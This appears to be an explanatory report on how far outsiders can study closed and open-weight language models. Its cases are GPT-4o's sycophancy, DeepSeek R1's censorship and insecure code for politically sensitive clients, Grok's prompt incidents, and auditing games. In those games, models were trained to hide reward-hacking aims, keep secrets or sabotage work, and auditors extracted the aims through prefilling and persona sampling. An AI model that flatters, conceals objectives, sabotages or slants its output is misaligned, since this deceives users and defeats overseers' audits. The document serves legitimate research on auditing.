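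OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about personality block a release, and to announce even subtle updates, as it had failed to do with this one. Its explanation is unusually frank, but it calls its view of the cause an early assessment. Outsiders can't test that view, because the dated versions of GPT-4o offered through the API all come from 2024, before the flattering update. OpenAI had good reason to stop serving the flattering version to the public, but it could have kept a copy for vetted researchers, as it did for a while with Codex.

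### One name, two behaviours

Later that year Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a group mostly based at Princeton, studied similar behaviour from outside in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had another language model play a troubled user with delusions, conspiracy theories or grand scientific ideas. Starting from 14 opening messages, they ran 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API. Two people scored every reply for harmful behaviours such as sycophancy and helpful ones such as suggesting professional help.

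In one study, the API models that OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's behaviour gave different results from the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. Testing only through the API would have overstated the harm from GPT-4o and understated the harm from GPT-5.

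They also compared their October results with an August run of the same test. GPT-5 had the same API name both times, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4o's scores barely changed between the runs. The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores), but a reversal this large is hard to explain by grading.

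The change was apparently an improvement, but a safety report on GPT-5 written in August would have been badly out of date by October, and readers could not have told this from the model's name. By the time the study appeared in April 2026, Gend's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models* had listed both GPT-4o and the GPT-5 version tested on the website among the models leaving ChatGPT that February.

### Three problems for research on closed models

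In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) use such difficulties to develop a framework for choosing a model. They describe three problems.

A result about a model supports predictions only if the model's name keeps referring to the same system. A company could largely solve this versioning problem by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping that version available for a reasonable time, and credibly assuring them of both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all of this.

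Outsiders can't tell whether a hosted language model's behavior comes from the model itself or from the system prompt, filters, web search and memory of past conversations around it. This is the credit assignment problem. If GPT-4o behaves differently on the website and through the API, any of these could be the cause, and the researcher has to trust the company that the underlying model is the same. The fallbacks that distorted Claude Fable 5's scores are another example.

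The information restriction problem is that a text reply leaves out the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, which some experiments need. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model has some grasp of physical objects by giving it a story in which a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something. The researcher then compares the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the next word. Leaves are an odd choice but would work, and water would not. A text reply might just say "clothes", which doesn't show how the model ranks the other two. The researcher could instead ask the model which ending makes more sense, but that tests a different skill, answering questions about sentences. Earlier research suggests that this favours larger and more heavily post-trained models, as many closed models are, so the substitute test may overrate them.

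The framework then sorts research by its aim:

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that some system can do a thing at all | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the company solves versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if it also solves credit assignment | Yes |
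| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only in principle, if it solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, because the work may need training data or code |

The row on measuring behaviour sets a lenient standard. If ChatGPT's versions were stable, a researcher could measure it as a finished product but still couldn't tell how much of the result came from the language model.

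Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever they can, and suggest that reviewers may reject papers that ignore these problems. Because large models are expensive to run, they point to cheap hosting companies, which they say solve the versioning problem. That is too optimistic, because Chauvin and colleagues detected suspected changes in hosted open-weight models.

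Michaelov and colleagues argue that a high test score is generally not a good enough reason to choose a closed model over an open one, because the score may not hold later. But for questions about what the strongest current systems can do, a closed model's score on a known date is better evidence than a stable score from a weaker open model.

### Where a closed model is enough

A single clear example can prove that a behaviour is possible. The transcript in which ChatGPT celebrated hunger shows that the product could give dangerous encouragement, and it is still evidence now that OpenAI has withdrawn that version. Readers can't query the model again and have to trust the record, so saved prompts, complete answers, dates and screenshots matter more than they do in research on open models.

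If a solution can be checked, it doesn't matter where it came from. For example, when a closed model suggests a mathematical proof, a mathematician can verify each step, and the proof stays valid after the company retires the model.

Closed models are also the right subject for research on the products people use. Kirgis and colleagues could have learned nothing from an open-weight model about ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI. Such a study describes a product during a certain period, so researchers have to repeat it after the product changes.

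In all these uses, one example proves that a behaviour can occur, but even a hundred conversations without it don't prove that it can't.

### Looking for a rare response

Suppose that a model answers a certain question with one particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 attempts. A company with millions of users would expect to see it regularly. A researcher who can only send the question and read the reply has to keep asking. The chance of seeing the sentence at least once in n independent attempts is

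1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

After 10,000 attempts, the chance of having seen the sentence at least once is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 29,956 attempts. At 500 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $150 for one question and $150,000 for a thousand. These figures hold only if the company doesn't change the model before the last attempt.

Access to the model's probabilities makes this much cheaper. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. With logarithms the product becomes a sum:

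log P(response) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

If the dangerous sentence has five tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, the probabilities multiply to 0.0001. Their logarithms are −3.91, −2.30, −0.69, −1.39 and −0.92, which add up to −9.21, the logarithm of 0.0001. The researcher gives the model the question followed by the sentence and gets all five probabilities from a single pass.

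Some research methods require probabilities for words that the researcher chooses. Closed APIs that return log probabilities give them only for the tokens the model wrote and a few of the most likely alternatives. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that provides them for any token a researcher chooses.

Sampling still has the advantage of directly estimating how often a model gives dangerous advice in any form. The model can word the same advice in thousands of ways, and one pass gives the probability of only one wording. A researcher can instead sample thousands of replies, sort them by content, and count how many contain the advice. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer also depends on that reasoning, so a researcher computing it would have to average over many reasoning texts.

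### What the APIs still allow

By November 2026 OpenAI's API had restricted or removed several of the controls that such experiments use.

| Control | What researchers use it for | OpenAI's API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities | Measuring rare responses, confidence and silent changes | Up to 20 tokens on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, far fewer or none on newer models |
| Sampling settings | Making answers more or less random | Mostly fixed for models that reason before answering |
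| Raw reasoning text | Studying how a model reaches its answer | Withheld, with a summary on request |
| Dated versions | Repeating an experiment on the same model | Available for most main models, but not for names ending in "chat-latest" |
| Retirement notice | Finishing or repeating work in time | Six months for main models, three for specialised ones, sometimes two weeks for previews |

The main sampling setting is temperature. The model divides its raw score for each possible token by the temperature before it converts the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely token almost certain. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 to reduce randomness. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who tried the same value got an error message that the model accepted only the default of 1. A fixed temperature of 1 makes small changes between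 versions harder to detect, but it doesn't hinder the search for rare responses, which a low temperature would almost eliminate.

These restrictions mostly depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. Users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, compiled a list and found that reasoning models generally take no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 accepts some because its reasoning is off by default. The API also rejects requests for log probabilities from reasoning models, according to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose reasoning can't be turned off. If the same rules still apply, researchers can't change Sol's sampling settings or get its log probabilities.

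OpenAI hides the raw text of its models' reasoning but charges customers for generating it, according to its documentation page *Reasoning models*. In one of the page's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens generated were reasoning, so the customer could read only 14% of the tokens they paid for. Customers can request a summary of the reasoning, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. A summary is a poor substitute for the raw text when checking whether the reasoning contains a plan that the answer conceals, because the summary may omit the plan.

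Anthropic and Google withhold log probabilities too, as Hsiao found. Michaelov and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't offer a way to guarantee that the same request always gets the same reply. They credit Anthropic with publishing parts of Claude's system prompt, which few companies do. Researchers who run an open-weight model can control all of these things. They can also write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, a common way to test how easily a model can be made to stop refusing.

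Dated versions are the most useful of the remaining controls, but they expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. It gave six months' notice for the original GPT-5, which will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. On 14 October 2026, however, it announced that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which return the fullest log probabilities, would close three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's list does not include a reason for the shorter notice. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, but few university groups could afford it.

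OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned copies shut down when the original model does, so a group that trained its own version of GPT-4.1 for an experiment will lose it eight days after the January cutoff.

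## Political steering in DeepSeek and Grok

The credit assignment problem makes political slant in a hosted chatbot hard to trace. In 2025 the chatbots DeepSeek and Grok both drew accusations of political steering. Outsiders could examine DeepSeek much more closely because the Chinese company behind it had published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, in January. Elon Musk's company xAI offered the current versions of Grok only as a hosted service.

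### Finding the refusals in R1

People who asked DeepSeek's app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or Taiwan's political status got refusals or the Chinese government's position. Sometimes the app cut off an answer or overwrote it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this to filters on DeepSeek's servers. Chinese law gives the company a reason to filter answers. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

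Nobody could tell from the app alone whether the model itself also refused. Because DeepSeek published the weights, testers could put the same questions to a copy running on machines it doesn't control. The app's filters don't apply to that copy, so any remaining refusals must come from the weights, as long as the testers add no restrictions.

The copy has to be the same model as the one in the app, and some early testers used a different model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. Fortune (2025) ran the eight-billion-parameter version on a MacBook, and the model answered questions about Tiananmen and the suppression of Uyghurs. A reader could have concluded from this test that all the censorship was in the app.

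Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed otherwise by testing R1 itself. They gathered questions on topics that China censors, using Reddit, Twitter and a language model as sources. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that refusals of requests for weapons and the like would not count as political censorship. They kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 would not properly answer. R1 gave a stock reply praising China's position on 97.3% of these and refused the rest outright. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering. The six small models responded similarly to at most 0.3% of the same questions.

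Alibaba seems to have put its restrictions on its website rather than in its model's weights. Its reasoning model QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran the weights, but was much stricter on the website. DeepSeek used both methods. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) observed its server filter through the API when they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. Such an error comes from the server, because a language model only produces text.

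In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning discussed the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Through the API, Qiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had dropped the subject or a hidden step had intervened. The security company CrowdStrike later ran the raw weights and saw R1 plan an answer in detail and then refuse to give it, so the model can withhold an answer it has planned without any outside filter.

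### How often R1 refuses

Published figures for DeepSeek's refusals differ so much that they seem to describe different products.

| Study | Questions | What counted as censorship | DeepSeek's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naseh and colleagues, second test | 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics | A refusal or a stock reply | Above 90% on 86 of the 96 topics |
| Pan and Xu | 145 on Chinese politics, asked 100 times each | A short reply containing a phrase such as "I cannot" | About 36% |
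| Qiu and colleagues | Comments on 646 censored topics | No reply, or a reply with none of the topic's words | 13% |

The first row comes from a separate, balanced set of questions, because the 10,030 were chosen for R1's failure to answer them and can't be used to measure how often it fails. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the studies' different definitions. A stock reply that Taiwan has always belonged to China counts as censorship in the first study, but could count as an answer in the other two because it mentions Taiwan and contains no apology. Pan and Xu also measured accuracy, and found that about 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China.

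R1's censorship also depends on the form of the request. The model showed none when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles. A company that used R1 only for translation might never notice the censorship, though it would be obvious at once in answers to customers' questions about Taiwan.

### Insecure code for politically sensitive clients

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether political steering affected work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 weights on 50 programming tasks. A system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model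 scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A human scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model correctly judged whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounds this 43% relative increase up to "almost 50%". R1 also refused to write code for the religious movement Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

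*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), an article in a security newsletter, raises the suspicion that CrowdStrike picked its worst example. CrowdStrike's report gives the rate of insecure code for only one combination of client and place, and a calculation supports the suspicion. Each version of the prompt got 250 answers, so the reported rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 expected from the baseline. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons. CrowdStrike made about 120 comparisons, so three or four gaps of this size could appear even if the added words had no effect.

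However, CrowdStrike says that several effects were statistically significant, and names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Chance is unlikely to explain effects on the subjects that the Chinese government finds most sensitive. The 45% refusal rate is also far too high to be due to chance. The evidence that R1 refuses some clients is therefore strong, and the evidence that it writes worse code for others is suggestive.

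Anyone can repeat R1's part of the experiment, since the weights haven't changed and CrowdStrike published the structure of its prompts and the words it added. But CrowdStrike did not name the two Western models it used for comparison. Uren gives a baseline of 16% for one of them, which makes R1 look like a normal coding model when the prompt names no client, but nobody can check that figure without knowing which model it was.

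### Perplexity's altered version

Open weights also let outsiders change model behavior they object to. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The Decoder reports that Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages, with factual answers, to retrain the model. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, calls the new model "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and describes a test on more than 1,000 examples.

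Naseh and colleagues checked this with their own questions. R1 1776 answered all 10,030 without a refusal or a stock reply, so Perplexity had removed the censorship that they could measure. They also compared its answers to a sample of 600 questions with answers they had managed to draw out of the original R1. Two OpenAI models acted as judges and rated the original more accurate in 62.5% and 58.2% of cases. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

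The judges can make mistakes too, and they came from a company with its own ideas about what a neutral answer looks like. But the result fits a common problem with retraining, in which a model that learns always to answer may also learn to answer when it doesn't know. Perplexity also steered the model by choosing which 300 topics counted as censored and which answers counted as factual.

### Three possible causes

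Running R1's weights shows that the model itself refuses, but not why. At least three explanations are possible. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on examples of approved answers, the model may have absorbed official views from Chinese text online, or general training in caution may have spread to politics.

Something in R1's post-training must have made it stricter, because the training text can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 was trained from the same base model as R1, yet it gave a stock reply or a refusal on only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. Selecting questions on which R1 had failed exaggerates the difference between the models, but hardly by enough to account for all of it.

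A developer could produce broad censorship from a short list of examples without intending every refusal that follows. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. Afterwards the model censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and to some questions on other Chinese topics that the examples never mentioned. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. Pan and Xu found a likely accident of this kind in DeepSeek, which refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong.

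CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. R1 might have learned to associate certain groups with something bad and then behaved worse when they came up. But CrowdStrike found the same effect, often stronger, in the Llama version that learned from R1's answers, and Naseh and colleagues found that this version censored only 0.15% of their questions. The weak code and the refusals may therefore have different causes. The most direct way to find out would be to read the examples from R1's post-training, but DeepSeek has not published them.

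### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X by bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. xAI fixed the problem within hours. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

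xAI promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team that works around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and every change leaves a record. This made Grok's instructions easier to inspect than most companies', but it did little to explain May. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mainly technical instructions in the published versions, and noted that xAI hadn't said how someone had gained such extensive access unnoticed. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

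The published prompts were more useful in July. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Reporters checked the public repository and found that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. xAI then removed the line, and this change was also visible in the repository.

Four days later xAI apologised and said that an update had revived old code for about 16 hours. According to xAI, this code included instructions to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of users' posts, which led Grok to copy extremist users, and the underlying language model was not at fault. This is plausible, but xAI was now blaming more than the line that reporters had found, and outsiders couldn't test which instruction mattered by removing each in turn from the X version of Grok. They could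 have pasted the published prompt into xAI's API, but that would have left out the software that selected posts for Grok to read.

### The searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a divisive subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for what Elon Musk had written. They could see this because the service displayed Grok's searches.

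Simon Willison repeated the experiment and saw the same search. He also got Grok to print its system prompt, which instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention consulting Musk. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended, and that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it consulted his views when someone asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

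Outsiders found the behaviour and ruled out the obvious cause, an instruction in the prompt, as far as a prompt recited by a model can be trusted. They couldn't test whether post-training had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, which no published prompt would reveal. A researcher with the weights could have switched off the search tool, removed the system prompt and measured how far Grok's answers still leaned towards Musk's. The question came up again in November, when, as Uren notes, Grok insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

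### Other companies' models

Few studies apply the same test to Chinese and American models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement about a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The researchers sent them in English to four Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and four American ones: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

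| Setting of the request | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The request is the same in each row, so general caution can't explain the difference between them. The Chinese models were also stricter about organising people than about criticism, and they refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government.

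The American models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Almost all their refusals were of requests to organise people, and the study doesn't establish why. The refusals may have been meant to protect the user, since organising a petition can be dangerous in China, but someone in Shanghai who wants help with a lawful petition is refused either way. The democratic settings included Washington and Atlanta, so these requests give no sign that American models shield their own government. But the study measured refusals, and a model can answer every question and still slant the answers. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

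A high overall refusal rate isn't evidence of political control either. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on topics from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1's refusal rate was 3.9%, higher than DeepSeek's in English (2.5%) or Chinese (2.7%), while GPT-5's was 1.2%.

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can study these American models the way Naseh and colleagues studied R1. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell whether a refusal comes from a model's weights or the company's servers, and this is also true of the Chinese services they tested.

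### Which claims outsiders could test

| Claim | Who could test it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek: R1 is a strong model | Anyone who can rent the hardware | CrowdStrike found its code comparable to that of leading models |
| DeepSeek: R1 cost much less to build than Western models | Only DeepSeek | Still "allegedly" in CrowdStrike's report ten months later |
| Perplexity: R1 1776 is uncensored and factual | Anyone, with the weights or a hosted copy | Naseh and colleagues confirmed the first part and doubted the second |
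| xAI: someone changed Grok's prompt without permission in May | Only xAI | Unconfirmed |
| xAI: old instructions caused the July posts | Only xAI, except for the published lines | Partly supported by the public record |
| xAI: Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts by its own inference | Users, by reading its searches and prompt | Consistent with what Willison found |

Outsiders could also check one another's findings about R1. If CrowdStrike exaggerated, another group can run all 121 versions of the prompt and publish the rates that CrowdStrike left out. This is expensive, so in practice only companies and well-funded laboratories can do it. They can establish how the model behaves, but they still depend on DeepSeek to learn why it behaves that way.

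Publishing system prompts takes a company little effort, and in July it let reporters find a relevant instruction within hours. But readers have to trust that the published text is the text in use. Users can ask the model to recite its prompt and compare the two, but the model may recite it wrongly, and a hosted service can use different prompts in different places. Publishing is also weakest against the kind of change that led xAI to adopt it, because someone who can edit Grok's prompt without a review can probably also leave the edit out of the public repository.

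## Hidden-objective audits with different levels of access

Outsiders who ran R1's weights found refusals built into the model, but they couldn't know what they had missed, because only DeepSeek knows what it trained the model to do. An auditing game avoids this problem. One group of researchers, the red team, deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and other groups, the blue teams, look for it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can give the teams different access and see which ones find it.

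### Four teams and one concealed aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game of this kind, which was run at Anthropic. Reward models score answers during post-training, and a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes. The red team invented 52 such mistakes, trained a model on documents that described them as research findings, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them.

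The model picked up odd habits, such as recommending bottled water too often. It also exploited mistakes that appeared only in the documents and had never earned it a reward. It therefore seems to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to hide this aim when asked about it.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. All three teams that had its weights and training data identified the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts through an API, did not.

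The winning teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might get around the secrecy training, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly, and can then see which features are active while the model answers a question.

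One of the prompting methods, user persona sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Secrecy training mostly affects how a model answers as the assistant, so the model may reveal more when it writes as the user. Searching the training data was probably the easiest way to find the hidden aim in this game, because the documents that planted the aim also described it. A team that found many research documents about reward-model mistakes would have had most of the answer.

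The result fits the view that access matters, but it is weak evidence. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team. The teams also differed in skill, and each could play only once, since nobody can search blind for a flaw they already know about. The API-only team lacked both the weights and the training data, and no team had only one of them, so the game can't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model.

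Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* followed in July 2025 and replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same auditing game any number of times. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal workings) found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early guess and stopped exploring others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling helped but lost some correct answers.

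Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to its agents winning the game. This is better evidence that internal inspection contributed than the human game provided. However, the company developed the agents on the same game it used to score them. The agents also lost track during long investigations in ways that people don't, so the tools that helped them may not be the ones that help people most.

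### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues had argued a year before the human game that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. Their case has several steps:

1. Because testers can't try every input, they tend to miss failures that only an unusual one sets off.
2. Tests can prove that a failure exists, but not that none does.
3. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't fill the gap, because the reasons a model gives for an answer often differ from what produced it.
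4. Internal inspection gives a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters conservative and liberal users in different ways. If a classifier reading the model's internal activity can't tell which kind of user is talking, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently.
5. Since further training can undo post-training, auditors should be able to fine-tune the model and look for harmful abilities that it still has.
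6. Documentation and training data help auditors trace a fault to its source and judge whether the developer acted responsibly. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access.

They conclude that more demanding audits need deeper access, and that every audit report should state what access the auditors had.

The second step is hard to dispute, and a calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit finds an existing flaw 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is flawed falls only from 50% to about 30%:

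0.5 × 0.42 / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

But the same formula applies to an audit that uses internal tools, so the fourth step depends on how well those tools work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are imperfect, that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers. They respond that the two approaches find different failures. Algorithms with access to a model's internals can produce attack prompts that look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to think of typing.

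The main reply is that behavioural testing often finds as much in practice as testing with deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives some reasons to expect this: the same black-box test works on any system, and it carries less risk than deeper access. The paper acknowledges that some audits may need more than black-box access and raises the question of which ones. Experiments since the 2025 game have begun to answer that question.

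### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three kinds of model to use information they denied having. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed encoded instructions, and the third answered questions as if the user were a man or, in another version, a woman. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

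Black-box methods worked best. The auditor guessed the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time with either of two methods: starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", or user persona sampling. Reading the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

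To choose which sparse autoencoder features to show the auditor, the researchers gave each feature *f* a score:

score(f) = (average activation of f on the selected tokens) × log(1/d)

Here *d* is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. The formula ranks common features lower, since they carry little information. If two features are equally strong, one that is active on 1 token in 1,000 scores ten times as high as one that is active on half of all tokens, because log(1,000) is 6.9 and log(2) is 0.69.

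When someone asks one of these models for its secret, the model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its internal activity. Even an auditor who can read everything inside the model still needs an input that makes it use the relevant knowledge.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version against confessing, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training.

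The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write its system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous, since a real audit with nine false accusations for every true one would be hard to act on.

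| Extra tool | What access it needs | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Chat and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | Control of the raw text that the model receives | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's lines | Control of the raw text | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many openings for the target's answers | Control of the start of the answer | 51.6% |
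| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Chat and system prompts | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. When the agent had to use the same methods without a second model writing the inputs, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. The tools' advantage over chat therefore came largely from trying many varied inputs. The agent often neglected tools that it had to operate itself, and it never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

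The white-box tools had more mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where the agent discovered a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the tool that writes openings for answers.

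Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this bias. However, when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

These comparisons may somewhat understate how useful internal inspection is. The sparse autoencoder and two similar tools showed the agent readings from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that depends on who is asking, whereas the agent could use hints to direct the best black-box tools at a suspicion. The agent was also poor at interpreting the readings. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming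 competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A skilled person might have done better with the same readings.

AuditBench also helps explain the results of the 2025 game. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on models taught through documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but 22.2% on models taught through conversations and given the stronger kind. Marks and colleagues also taught their model its aim partly through documents, so it was probably one of the easier kinds to audit. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behavioural testing found more than internal inspection overall, but neither worked well on the models that concealed their flaws best.

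### When the flaw is sabotage or underperformance

Anthropic has also tested its own audit procedure (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated program produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly without examining their internals.

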